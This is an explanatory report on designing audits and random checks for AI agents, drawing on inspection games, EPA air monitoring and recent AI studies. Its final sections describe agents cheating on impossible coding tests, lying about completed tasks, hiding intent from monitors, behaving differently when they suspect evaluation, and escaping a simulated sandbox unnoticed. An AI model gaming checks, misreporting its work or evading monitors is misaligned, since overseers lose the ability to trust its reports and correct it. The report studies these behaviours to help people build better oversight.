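Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, estimate how well a new agent will perform from the logs of an earlier system and a limited number of fresh trials, called probes. The old logs may barely cover some of the situations that the new agent will often meet. Li and colleagues therefore choose the probes to minimise

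sum of (share in the new agent's work)² ÷ (share in the logs and probes combined)

over all combinations of situation and action. The sum is 1 if the combined data match the new agent's work exactly. It grows without limit as the data approach zero coverage of something the agent does.

For example, suppose that complex tasks will make up 20% of the new agent's work but make up only 2% of 1,000 logged tasks. The sum is then 0.8² ÷ 0.98 + 0.2² ÷ 0.02 ≈ 2.65. Adding 200 probes with the new agent's normal mix of tasks lowers it to 1.47, while adding 200 complex ones lowers it to about 1.00. The complex probes target tasks with little logged data, whether or not anything looks suspicious. The full method must also plan how to reach the situations to be tested, since an agent can get to some of them only by way of others, and it updates its plan after each batch of probes.

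In two simulated control tasks and a study using real driving logs from Waymo, the method estimated performance more accurately than using the logs alone or placing probes in other ways. If performance is measured by whether each action is faulty, the result is an error rate. The calculation weights each observation by the new agent's share divided by the combined share, much as an audit weights verdicts by inclusion probability. It needs some data on everything the new agent does, and even then the result is only approximately unbiased because the shares are estimated too. The auditor must also know how likely the new agent is to take each action in each situation. The method may be hard to apply to coding agents, whose sessions seldom repeat exactly the same situation.

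Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *BRA-Audit*, place checks in teams of AI agents, where one agent's error can spread into the others' work. Their method gives each output a weight equal to

rounds since its author's last audit × (1 + number of later outputs that depend on it).

If an agent was last audited three rounds ago and its output feeds four others, that output has a weight of 3 × 5 = 15. This weight counts again in every later output that the unchecked material reaches. The method adds audit points one at a time, placing each where it removes the most unchecked weight, until the budget runs out. At each point, an AI auditor reads the work leading up to it, back to the previous audit points. If the auditor finds a problem, the team redoes the affected part.

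On a set of coordination puzzles called AgentsNet, teams of agents scored 0.816 without interference and 0.441 when some agents produced corrupted work. BRA-Audit raised the lower score to 0.821. PeerGuard, which inspects agents in every round, reached 0.836, but BRA-Audit used 17% fewer tokens.

These audits can protect a team's work, but they don't give an unbiased error rate. The method picks audit points by a fixed calculation, so no output has a known chance of review between 0 and 1, and some may have no chance. It also favours outputs that connect many others, and these outputs may contain more inherited errors than usual. A company using it would need a separate random sample to measure how often its agents fail.

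### Splitting a review budget

The company in the worked example can combine targeted and random checks by drawing separate random samples from flagged and unflagged changes. Suppose it can review 400 changes a month. The table shows how many faults different splits of these reviews between the two groups find on average, and how precisely they measure the 3% error rate.

| Split of 400 reviews | Faults found | Standard error (points) |
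|---|---:|---:|
| 400 flagged | 180 | No estimate |
| 300 flagged, 100 unflagged | 136 | 1.06 |
| 200 flagged, 200 unflagged | 93 | 0.75 |
| 100 flagged, 300 unflagged | 49 | 0.63 |
| Simple random sample | 12 | 0.84 |

The even split finds nearly eight times as many faults as the simple random sample and measures the error rate more precisely. This works because the monitor is fairly good. If its flags were worthless, the even split would find only 12 faults and its standard error would rise to 1.15 points, though the estimate would still be unbiased.

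The company should base the number of random reviews on the precision it needs, not on a fixed percentage of the budget. With 1,000 reviews, it could read all 400 flagged changes and 600 random unflagged ones. It would find about 188 faults and estimate the error rate with a standard error of 0.42 percentage points. If that is precise enough, any further reviews can go to suspicious-looking changes. If the budget shrinks and the company still needs a reliable error rate, it should cut the targeted reviews first, as the IRS did for 2020.

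If reviewers name suspicious changes before the random draw, the company can include them in the same design by reading all of them as a separate group in which each change counts once. If a complaint arrives after the draw, the company should fix the fault but count it in the estimate only if the change was already in the sample, because the random sample already represents the unsampled changes.

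The random reviews also provide a baseline for judging reviewers' hunches. If 10% of the unflagged changes that reviewers pick are faulty, compared with 1.25% of those drawn at random, the reviewers are noticing signs of faults that the monitor misses, and their picks should get a larger share of the review budget. If the two rates are about the same, the company loses little by giving those reviews to the random sample.

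## What happens when those being checked can predict the checks?

The ways of splitting the review budget described above assume that the company's choice of what to check doesn't affect where faults occur. But people who gain from poor work can put it where they expect no check. Game theorists study this problem with inspection games, which model an inspector with limited resources who verifies that another party meets its obligations when that party has an incentive to break them (von Stengel, 2014). Researchers have applied these games to arms control, tax audits, fare evasion and pollution.

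### When cheating pays

Suppose the company buys its 10,000 monthly code changes from a contractor, who has agreed to test each one. Skipping the tests saves the contractor *g* hours if nobody checks the change. If the company does check it, the contractor has to redo the work and pay a penalty, for a net loss of *F* hours. If the chance of a check is *q*, skipping the tests gains the contractor on average

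(1 − *q*) × *g* − *q* × *F*.

This is positive whenever *q* is below *g*/(*g* + *F*). If the contractor saves 1 hour when unnoticed and loses 9 when caught, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. At exactly 10% the contractor is indifferent, and the examples below assume they do the tests in that case.

The 10% threshold applies to the chance of getting caught, so the company must check more often if its reviewers miss things. A reviewer who notices skipped tests half the time has to check 20% of the changes. A reviewer who notices only 13.6% of them, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers refused, would have to check about 74%. If reviewers notice fewer than 10% of cases, cheating remains worthwhile even when they check every change.

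An average rate of 10% isn't enough if the checks are uneven. Suppose the company checks half of the changes at a rate of 20% and never checks the other half. A contractor who knows which half goes unchecked can skip the tests on those 5,000 changes at no risk. The extra checks on the first half achieve nothing, because 10% was already enough there.

The threshold also depends on how much the contractor gains by skipping the tests. If skipping them saves 3 hours on a complex change and the loss is still 9 hours, the company must check 25% of the complex changes.

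### Why it helps to commit to a policy

Suppose the company spends 1 hour on each check, which always reveals skipped tests, and loses 20 hours to each untested change that slips through. If the contractor tests everything, the company can save time by not checking. But then the contractor has no reason to test, so the company would want to check every change, and the contractor would start testing again.

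The only stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium, in which both sides act at random and neither can do better by changing its own behaviour. The company checks 10% of changes, so the contractor does equally well whether it runs the tests or skips them. The contractor skips the tests on 5% of changes. At that rate, a check saves 0.05 × 20 = 1 hour on average and takes 1 hour, so the company gains nothing by checking more or less often. The company loses an average of 1 hour per change, or 10,000 hours a month.

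If the company could instead commit to checking 10% of changes whatever happens, the contractor would test everything. The company would then spend only 1,000 hours a month on checks and lose nothing to untested work. The contractor does equally well with or without this commitment.

Commitment also changes the effect of a penalty. If the contractor's loss rises from 9 hours to 19, the threshold falls to 5%. Without commitment, the company checks half as often, and the contractor still skips the tests on 5% of changes because the skipping rate depends on the company's costs. With commitment, the contractor tests everything and the company saves another 500 hours.

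Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, describe an inspector who leads the game by announcing a strategy and committing to it. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, conclude that, under reasonable assumptions, the other party responds by complying.

Such a commitment is hard to keep. The company's 1,000 monthly checks find no skipped tests, so they look like a waste, and a manager under pressure may cut them. Publishing the rate makes cuts harder, because the contractor can count the checks and notice if they become rarer. The company must also avoid using up its checks early. When the inspector in the game has a fixed number of inspections, commitment produces legal behaviour only while some remain, according to a talk abstract from MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute. If the company's reviewers finish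 their monthly quota on the 20th and the contractor knows it, the checks no longer deter the contractor from skipping tests on changes submitted after that date.

In *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games*, Leshem and Tabbach consider cases where enforcement can repair harm as well as deter it. Enforcers who wait can match how much they enforce to how much cheating occurs, so the value of committing first depends on the circumstances.

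### What the company can announce

The company can publish what fraction of changes it checks, but it has to keep secret which ones it will check until the contractor has handed in the work. If it announced in advance which 1,000 changes it would check, the chance of a check would be 100% for those and zero for the other 9,000. A rule such as "every tenth change" has the same weakness, because the contractor can count changes to work out which ones will be checked. The simplest protection is to draw at random after the contractor has submitted a change and can no longer edit it.

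Keeping checks secret works less well when checks are scarce. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) uses speeding drivers to explain when a school should tell students what a test will cover. If there are so few police that drivers are unlikely to be fined anywhere, drivers who don't know where the police are will speed everywhere. Announcing which stretch of road the police are watching at least slows drivers down there.

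In the contractor example, the threshold is 10%. The table shows how many changes the company can protect with different numbers of checks. In the last column, the company announces which group of changes it will cover and checks a secret random 10% of that group.

| Checks available | Rate if spread evenly | Changes protected if spread evenly | Changes protected if concentrated and announced |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
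| 300 | 3% | 0 | 3,000 |
| 600 | 6% | 0 | 6,000 |
| 900 | 9% | 0 | 9,000 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Spreading checks evenly works better if people are easier to deter. If a 5% chance of being checked is enough to deter a contractor, spreading 600 checks evenly protects all 10,000 changes, while concentrating them at a 10% rate protects only 6,000. Lazear therefore recommends concentrated incentives for people who find it hard to do what the test is meant to encourage. For students who struggle to learn, that means announcing the exact requirements. More able students may study the whole subject if they don't know what will be on the test.

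Police forces sometimes announce crackdowns, such as a week of speed checks on certain roads. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) shows that this can be the best use of limited resources even if drivers on those roads are no more likely to speed than others. Traffic data from the Belgian police supported the theory's implications. A company with 600 checks could do something similar by drawing six of its ten projects at random each month and announcing which ones it will check. The other four would go unchecked that month, but no project would be permanently exempt.

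### Making every lie equally unprofitable

People can also avoid checks by misdescribing what they submit. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study this with a model of benefit claims. Each person belongs to a type, such as a level of need, which the auditor can't see without an audit. People report a type and receive the payment for it. The auditor commits to an audit rate for each report, and an audited liar pays a penalty. The value of a false report is therefore

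payment − audit rate × penalty.

This value doesn't depend on the liar's true type, so everyone who lies prefers the same report, or is indifferent among several equally good ones. For the same reason, the value of the best lie is a threshold for everyone. People tell the truth if their honest payment is above it and lie if their honest payment is below it.

To stop lies at the lowest cost, the auditor chooses rates that make the false reports worth the same amount, *u*:

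audit rate = (payment − *u*) ÷ penalty.

Suppose the payments are $100, $300 and $600, and the penalty is twice the payment. The table gives the rates for two values of *u*.

| Reported need | Payment | Penalty | Audit rate, *u* = $100 | Audit rate, *u* = $200 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | $100 | $200 | 0% | 0% |
| Middle | $300 | $600 | 33% | 17% |
| High | $600 | $1,200 | 42% | 33% |

With the first set of rates, a person with low need expects $100 from either lie, the same as from telling the truth. With the second set, people with low need lie, while the others are still honest. The auditor might prefer the second set if it saves more on audits than the false claims cost.

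If the auditor instead checked middle and high reports at the same 37.5% rate, a false middle report would be worth $75 and a false high report $150, so people with low need would claim high need. The company in the worked example faces a similar problem if it checks complex changes more often than routine ones and lets the contractor label them, because the contractor can call an untested complex change routine.

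Das and colleagues assume that when several outcomes are stable, people settle on the one that is worst for the auditor. An auditor should therefore set rates slightly above the threshold. In one of their examples, with two types and a threshold of 25%, an auditor who checks at exactly 25% is guaranteed only 0.25 per person, because everybody might lie. Just above 25%, everybody is honest and the payoff is almost 1.875 per person.

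Das and colleagues prove that, when the auditor pays for each audit and has no fixed limit on audits, the best fixed audit rates do at least as well as a rule that adapts to the reports, such as auditing more when suspiciously many people claim high need. People care only about the audit rates they end up facing, so some set of fixed rates can produce any behaviour that an adaptive rule can.

The proof assumes that no individual can noticeably change the overall mix of reports, that the auditor knows how common each type is, and that every audit of a false report exposes it. It also assumes that the penalty grows no faster than the payment in percentage terms, which holds for a penalty equal to a multiple of the payment plus a fixed fee. The first assumption would fail for a company that gets most of its code changes from one contractor, because that contractor can shift the whole mix of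 reports.

A fixed audit budget creates another difficulty, because each liar is less likely to be audited when more people lie. Suppose 70% of people have low need, 20% have middle need and 10% have high need. If everybody is honest, the first set of rates requires auditing only about 11% of all claimants. But if everybody claims high need, the same number of audits gives each claimant an 11% chance of being audited, and a false claim is worth about $470. Lying is then the best choice for everyone with low or middle need. Under the formula in Das and colleagues' analysis, the auditor can rule out this outcome only if the budget covers more than 25% of claimants.

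### Air monitors on a published schedule

The best field evidence comes from the air monitors that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses to decide whether each county meets the legal limits for particulate matter. These tiny particles harm the heart and lungs, and counties that exceed the limits face costly restrictions. Many monitors used to collect a sample only every sixth day, which cost about $21,000 a year per site, compared with $41,000 for daily sampling. The EPA published each year's sampling dates in advance.

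Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2013 to study air pollution on the five days of each six-day cycle when monitors took no samples. The satellite passed over at about 10:30 each morning and measured how much sunlight the particles in the air blocked. Zou compared days with and without sampling around 1,193 monitoring sites in 563 counties. Because a six-day cycle moves through all the days of the week, ordinary weekly patterns such as commuting can't explain a difference between sampled and unsampled days.

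Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, a difference about as large as that between weekdays and weekends. Pollution was nearly constant over the five unmonitored days and dropped only on the sampling day. The gap was over 7% when the previous month's pollution had exceeded the annual limit, but there was no detectable gap when pollution had been far below the limit.

Several comparisons suggest that the schedule caused the gap:

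- Sites with daily monitoring had no gap.
- More than 800 sites that measured other pollutants, mostly on the same schedule but with no legal limit to meet, had none either.
- At 490 sites where monitoring ended, a gap of about 2.1% disappeared afterwards, even though the official calendar continued.

At the sites where monitoring ended, pollution rose on the former sampling days and changed little on the others. This suggests that polluters had been reducing pollution on sampling days rather than simply moving it to other days.

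Local governments may have helped by issuing public warnings, which ask people to drive less and save energy when the air is bad. Zou studied 6,232 of these warnings and found that officials were about 10% more likely to issue one on a sampling day. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood product manufacturers, which often run below capacity and can shift production more easily than power plants can. But the satellite data don't show which factories or officials changed their behaviour.

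According to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025), industry representatives told the EPA that planning production around the monitors would not be economical. That is a reasonable argument against constant manipulation, but Zou's results mainly suggest occasional cutbacks when a county is close to the limit.

The inspectors analyzed 1,187 sites from 2014 to 2020, and their results only partly agree with Zou's. They found that pollution was about 9% higher on unmonitored days at sites that sampled every third day, whereas Zou found a gap of less than 0.3% that could be due to chance. Their result for sites that sampled every sixth day was inconclusive. Pollution was also about 4% higher when daily monitors were off, although these are scheduled to run every day.

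The second analysis is weaker evidence of strategic behaviour. The inspectors didn't exclude wildfires or account for other influences on pollution, and they used modelled pollution levels based partly on readings from ground monitors. They stress that they found no malicious behaviour at any specific site. The EPA replied that its own analyses, which it did not share, did not support the findings. Even so, the consequences could be serious, because 31 of the 173 sites with worse air when the monitor was off would go from meeting the limit to exceeding it if the gap were taken into account.

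The EPA stopped publishing the schedule in December 2024 and has agreed to keep it off its website, according to an official from the inspector general's office in Federal News Network's *Does your air quality data tell the whole story?* (2026). However, state and local agencies still receive the dates. If local governments coordinate some of the cutbacks, as the timing of their warnings suggests, then one of the parties with a reason to use the schedule still has it. Zou had already doubted that a random schedule drawn at the start of the year would stay hidden from polluters. Drawing dates at short notice would be safer but harder to organise, because technicians have to visit these monitors to collect the filters.

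Keeping the dates secret also doesn't help if the party being checked can switch off the check. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) found that a monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on days with a pollution alert. They then tested more than 1,300 monitors and found clusters with similar patterns in 14 metropolitan areas.

Those being checked can also get around a secret schedule if they see the results live. The EPA Office of Inspector General describes a company in Texas that received readings from a nearby monitor every five minutes and allegedly used them to adjust its emissions. Oklahoma had given the same company similar access but withdrew it after the same kind of allegation. The equivalent for code changes would be a contractor who sees the monitor's score while editing and can keep rewriting an untested change until the monitor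 no longer flags it.

### What foreseeable checks measure

Weighting can't correct this kind of distortion. Suppose the company announces which 1,000 of the 10,000 changes it will check, after drawing them at random. The contractor takes care with those, and 1% of them are faulty. Of the other 9,000, 4% are faulty. The true error rate is

0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 4% = 3.7%.

Every change had a 10% chance of review, so the 10 faults that the reviewers found give a weighted estimate of 100 faults, or 1%. This is a proper probability sample with correct weights, but the true figure is 3.7 times as high.

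The proof that Horvitz–Thompson weighting is unbiased treats each change as either faulty or sound, whether or not anyone reviews it. Here that is not true. Let *Y*₁ be 1 if a change would be faulty when the contractor expects a check, and *Y*₀ be 1 if it would be faulty otherwise. Reviewers only ever see *Y*₁, so over repeated draws the weighted estimate averages

(1/*N*) × sum of (*π* × *Y*₁ ÷ *π*) = average of *Y*₁.

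This is the error rate under observation. Reviewing more of the announced changes measures it more precisely but reveals nothing about *Y*₀.

Air quality data have the same problem. Suppose a county's monitor measures an average of 14.5 micrograms per cubic metre on sampling days, and pollution is 7% higher on the other five days of each six-day cycle. The true average is about 15.3, above the annual limit of 15 that applied during Zou's study, but the county appears to comply.

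Knowing where checks happen, not just when, can also distort the results. HKUST's *Public Policy Bulletin* (2025) reports that local officials in China focused clean-up efforts around air monitors. A comparison with satellite data showed that this made the monitors less representative of air quality across the city.

If the draw is secret, the contractor can't treat the sampled changes differently, so the weighted estimate is again right on average. But the estimate describes the contractor's behaviour only under the current policy. When the contractor knows that 12% of changes are checked, it tests everything, and the reviewers may find very few faults. If the company cuts the rate to 5% because of this, skipping the tests becomes profitable and the old error rate no longer applies.

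A company that has relied on announced checks can test whether the unchecked work has more faults by secretly reviewing a random sample of the changes it said it would not check. In the example, the company would find 8 faults on average in 200 such reviews, compared with 2 if the contractor took equal care with everything. The company could do the same with AI agents, which experiments have tested for similar behaviour.

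## Do AI agents behave differently depending on what gets checked?

Two things could lead an AI agent to do worse work where nobody checks. The agent could reason about the checks, as the contractor in the inspection game does, and cut corners where it expects none. Or its training could have rewarded faults that reviewers failed to notice, so that it produces such faults without considering reviewers.

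Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, describe how training can have this effect. They call a behaviour "incentivized" if training makes it more likely, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. In their model, a persuasive but wrong answer earns an extra reward, and the model loses part of its reward if an auditor catches the mistake. Training favours correct answers only if

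audit probability × reward lost when caught > extra reward for a wrong answer.

If a model earns 1 extra point for a wrong answer but loses 10 points when caught, the auditor must check more than 10% of answers to deter wrong ones, the same threshold as for the contractor. But the model doesn't need to know the audit rate to respond to it, because training reinforces whatever has scored well.

A secret random draw works against an agent that reasons about checks, but not against faults that reviewers overlook.

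### How training can favour unnoticed faults

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses AI agents that do safety research, and assumes that they are not scheming, meaning that they don't covertly pursue a hidden aim. Developers train models partly on human approval. On some tasks, such as judging what an experiment implies, human judgement is systematically flawed, so approval doesn't show that the work is correct. Training then removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.

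Suppose half of the agent's 300 faulty changes have obvious faults and half have subtle ones. Reviewers read every change, noticing 80% of the obvious faults and 20% of the subtle ones. If training removes the same share of each kind, the agent's next 10,000 changes look like this:

| | Obvious faults | Subtle faults | All faults | Noticed by reviewers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 150 | 150 | 300 | 150 (50%) |
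| After training | 30 | 120 | 150 | 48 (32%) |

The agent has improved, but less than it seems. Faults have halved, while the faults that reviewers notice have fallen by 68%. If the company corrects the new count with the old catch rate of 50%, it will estimate 96 faults when there are 150. The result would be worse if some subtle faults made the work look better, because training would then make those faults more common.

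There is good evidence that models produce work that looks better than it is. Bowkis and colleagues cite convincing but false mathematical proofs and exaggerated accounts of incomplete work. They also cite developers' own tests, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 lied about completing a task in 29% of samples. However, people noticed all of these faults, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch.

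Training against a monitor provides more direct evidence. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) summarises a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues. A monitor that read a model's written reasoning caught 95% of two kinds of cheating, while one that saw only actions and outputs caught 60%. But when the model was trained too hard against the monitor, it learned to hide its intent and kept cheating. *CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a training run, which Anthropic rolled back, in which agents learned to address reviewers whom their instructions never mentioned.

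The same pressure may have shifted the faults in agents' everyday work towards those that reviewers miss, but this is still a conjecture. Bowkis and colleagues ran no experiment of their own. They also point out that, in most fields, later experiments or real-world failures expose mistakes that reviewers missed. A missed fault that crashes a program can therefore still count against the agent in later training. The pressure should be strongest where nothing exposes the fault later, as with an analysis that gives the right number for the wrong reason.

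A company could test this on its own agents by having experts closely re-examine a random sample of changes from before and after a model update, including changes that ordinary reviewers had passed. If the reviewers caught a smaller share of the faults after the update, the remaining faults have become harder to see.

### When a model's own report decides what gets checked

Reviewers often check the parts of an agent's work where it says it was unsure or did something important. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies the incentives this creates when a model explains its answers. The model answers a question and rates from 0 to 1 how much each factor in the input influenced the answer. A verifier then changes one factor at a time and measures how often the answer changes.

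In one example, the model must say which of two candidates a manager is likely to hire for a job that requires punctuality. Changing the favoured candidate from a White man to an Asian woman leaves the answer the same, so identity has an influence of 0. Removing the punctuality requirement reverses the answer, so that factor has an influence of 1. The verifier must query the model several times for each factor, so checking them all would take too many queries.

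For each factor it checks, the verifier subtracts the squared difference between the reported and measured influence from the model's score. If the true influence is *d* and the verifier measures it with *n* trials, a report of *p* costs on average

(*p* − *d*)² + *d*(1 − *d*)/*n*.

The first term is zero for an honest report. The second comes from measurement noise, which penalizes even an honest model. If the chance of a check doesn't depend on the report, the model can't avoid this penalty by changing its report, so honesty gives the best score.

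If the verifier checks factors in proportion to the model's ratings of their importance, a factor rated 0 is never checked and so never penalized, while an honest rating can be penalized because of noise in the check. Suppose there are two factors, each with a true influence of 0.5, and the verifier can check one of them with three trials. The table gives the average penalty under different audit rules.

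| How the verifier uses its one check | Honest report | Both factors rated 0 |
|---|---:|---:|
| In proportion to the ratings | 0.083 | 0 |
| Always at random | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 10% at random, the rest by ratings | 0.083 | 0.033 |
| 30% at random, the rest by ratings | 0.083 | 0.100 |

A model that rates everything 0 gets no checks based on its ratings, but it may still be checked if the verifier makes a minimum share of its checks at random. In this example, honesty becomes the better choice once that share exceeds 25%. With ten trials per factor instead of three, there is less noise and about 9% is enough. The total number of checks doesn't increase, because the random checks replace some that the verifier would have made anyway.

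A bonus for each reported factor doesn't solve the problem, because it encourages the model to call irrelevant factors important. A moderate exaggeration reduces the model's reward by less than the bonus adds.

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory with three Qwen models and two DeepSeek models on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks, covering social bias, school mathematics, questions about several paragraphs, and common-sense yes-or-no questions. They first used the measured influences to calculate what a perfectly rational agent would report. If checks followed the ratings, the agent would rate 37% of the factors 0 to avoid scrutiny. It would be honest about all of them if checks were independent of the report, and about roughly 98% with a 10% floor. Two other scoring formulas gave similar results.

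The formal proof for the floor compares honesty only with rating everything 0, so it doesn't rule out subtler distortions. In the numerical tests, honesty also beat those when the floor was at least 10%.

The real models then chose from a menu of reports, with instructions to maximise their reward. When the menu listed each report's expected reward, they almost always suppressed the factors under proportional checks and reported honestly under independent checks. This mainly shows that the models can pick the largest number from a list. When they saw only a description of the audit rule, they adapted much less. In repeated games with feedback on their scores, their reports shifted in the predicted direction, most clearly for the two strongest models.

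Current models therefore seem poor at working out such incentives on their own. Su (2026) similarly found in *Incentive-Responsive Agents* that incentive wording in prompts had no detectable effect on how often two models completed tasks, although the experiment didn't measure honesty. Training could still teach a model to under-report if low ratings repeatedly earned better scores.

A minimum rate of random checks is useful even without such an incentive. When Zhang and colleagues simply asked for ratings, the models often understated how much a person's race, gender or age had influenced their answers. A verifier who checked only the factors a model called important would tend to miss these understatements. Likewise, a company that reviews only the changes an agent describes as risky learns nothing about risks the agent leaves out.

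### Does telling an agent about a check reduce cheating?

Ghosh tested this with programming tasks that an agent can't complete honestly, because one of the visible tests contradicts the task's specification. Any solution that passes all the tests must therefore be a cheat. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 22 of 60 such tasks. Ghosh then repeated the tasks, adding one sentence to the instructions each time:

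- A notice that an AI reviewer would read the full transcript reduced the number to 8.
- A notice that a person would review the work reduced it to 6.
- The sentence "This session is recorded." also reduced it to 6.
- An instruction not to special-case tests, meaning not to write code just to fit a particular test, reduced it to 1.

On ordinary versions of the tasks, Sonnet solved 28 or 29 out of 30 whichever sentence it saw. This rules out a large loss of useful work, but not a small one.

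If the notices worked through the threat of detection, Sonnet might have moved its cheating somewhere that appeared unchecked. To test this, Ghosh kept the recording notice and added a tool falsely described as unrecorded. Sonnet cheated in 4 of 60 runs and used the tool in 7, but never used it to write the cheating code. Four cheats are too few to rule out that up to about half of such cheating would go through the tool. But total cheating also stayed low, compared with 24 cheats in a fresh set of runs without any notice. The experiment makes a full return to the old level very unlikely, but it would probably have missed a rise half that size.

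Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, tested ideas from criminology on AI agents, including that a guardian's presence deters crime. They gave five models 20 small coding tasks, each with one test that contradicted the specification. In half of the 600 runs, the instructions warned that a human auditor would review every file change. Across the five models, the odds of cheating were 40% lower with the warning, but the 95% interval ran from 65% lower to 2% higher. The effect was not statistically significant after a correction for testing several hypotheses.

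Individual models differ widely from the average. The table gives the share of runs in which each model cheated, including two models that Ozer and Nti added later. The last column comes from separate runs with one added instruction to follow the specification, leave the contradictory test failing and report the conflict. For Ghosh's experiment, that column gives the result of the instruction not to special-case tests.

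| Study and model | No notice | Notice of review or recording | Told what to do |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ghosh: Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 37% | 10–13% | 2% |
| Ozer and Nti: Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ozer and Nti: Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ozer and Nti: GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Ozer and Nti: DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% | 0% |
| Ozer and Nti: Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% | 0% |
| Ozer and Nti: Kimi K3 (added later) | 95% | 43% | 0% |
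| Ozer and Nti: Gemini 3.6 Flash (added later) | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Both experiments tested Sonnet 5.5, so the choice of model can't be the only reason for the different results. Ozer and Nti told the agents to follow the specification and not to edit the tests, while Ghosh allowed changes to the tests. The experiments also used different tasks. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, Sonnet never cheated even without the auditor warning, so the warning couldn't reduce its cheating.

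The other models did cheat there, and the warning affected some but not others. Ozer and Nti compared individual models only after seeing the overall results, so these differences need confirmation. But a drop as large as Kimi K3's, from 95% to 43%, is unlikely to be due to chance.

An agent can also take a warning into account without behaving better. In the runs where DeepSeek cheated, it considered detection in its reasoning 18% of the time without the warning and 53% with it. For Qwen, the share rose from 17% to 62%. Neither model cheated noticeably less with the warning. In one run, Qwen edited a test despite the instructions and reasoned that a human auditor would understand why.

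In both experiments, telling agents what to do worked better than telling them that somebody would review their work. Ozer and Nti originally told the agents to follow the specification but also that a task would be accepted when all tests passed, without saying which mattered more. An agent could cheat because it misjudged the user's priorities, and a notice of review might help by suggesting that the user cares about honest work. Ghosh's results fit this explanation. When asked for a final report, Claude models admitted all 55 cheats in the main study, which would be strange if they had been trying to escape detection. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus mentioned none of their 52 cheats.

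CheatBench, a benchmark by Phan and colleagues, tests agents on a wider range of work, including designing proteins, writing stories, locating photographs and playing chess. In most tasks, a planted clue leads to something the agents shouldn't use, such as another candidate's answer. Nine of the ten categories measure how often agents cheat, and the other measures how far their answers shift towards the user's opinions. Nine agents' average scores across all ten categories ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7.

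Adding the sentence "Don't cheat!" lowered the average score from 47% to 3% for GPT-6 Astra and from 46% to 13% for Claude Fable 5.1. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell only from 75% to 59%, and a reminder to do its own work raised it to 80%. A clear rule therefore doesn't stop every model from cheating, although one did eliminate cheating in Ozer and Nti's small tasks.

Agents in CheatBench cheated in 75% of the runs in which they voiced suspicion that somebody was testing their honesty, and in 62% of the others. This comparison doesn't show how suspicion affects cheating, because Phan and colleagues didn't assign suspicion at random. An agent that finds the planted clue has both a reason to suspect a test and an opportunity to cheat. For example, if 69% of the agents that voiced no suspicion found a clue and 90% of those cheated, while the rest had no opportunity, the group's overall cheating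 rate would be 62%. If all the suspicious agents had found a clue and 75% of them cheated, suspicion would have reduced cheating from 90% to 75% among agents with the same opportunity.

The result shows that suspicion is not a reliable deterrent. In one run, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's protein designs because that would misrepresent its abilities, then opened them in its next action.

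A company that wants to use a notice should put it in every session, so that it doesn't distort a secret random audit. If only the audited sessions carried a notice, and the agent behaved like Sonnet in Ghosh's experiment, reviewers would measure a cheating rate of about 10% when the rate in the other sessions was 37%. The notice should also be there from the start, because 16 of the 55 cheats in Ghosh's main study were already in the agent's first version of the code.

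The company can test whether the notice works by first adding it to a random half of sessions. Suppose the fault rate is 3% without the notice and 1.5% with it. Reviewers would need to check about 1,500 independent changes from each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they checked only 100 from each half, they would find about 3 faults without the notice and 1 or 2 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

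### Can agents tell a check from ordinary work?

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems were weakening. Its post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of the properties are weakening faster than they had expected.

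AISI found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are being monitored, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The report also describes a test in which researchers asked models to leave a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can do, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected version, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all its runs ended in an unnoticed escape.

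This test measured what the models could do when asked, with Mythos's safeguards switched off, so it doesn't show how often they would try to escape in ordinary work. But the share of one model's actions that a monitor catches may be much higher than the share it would catch from the next model. A company should therefore measure the catch rate again after each major update.

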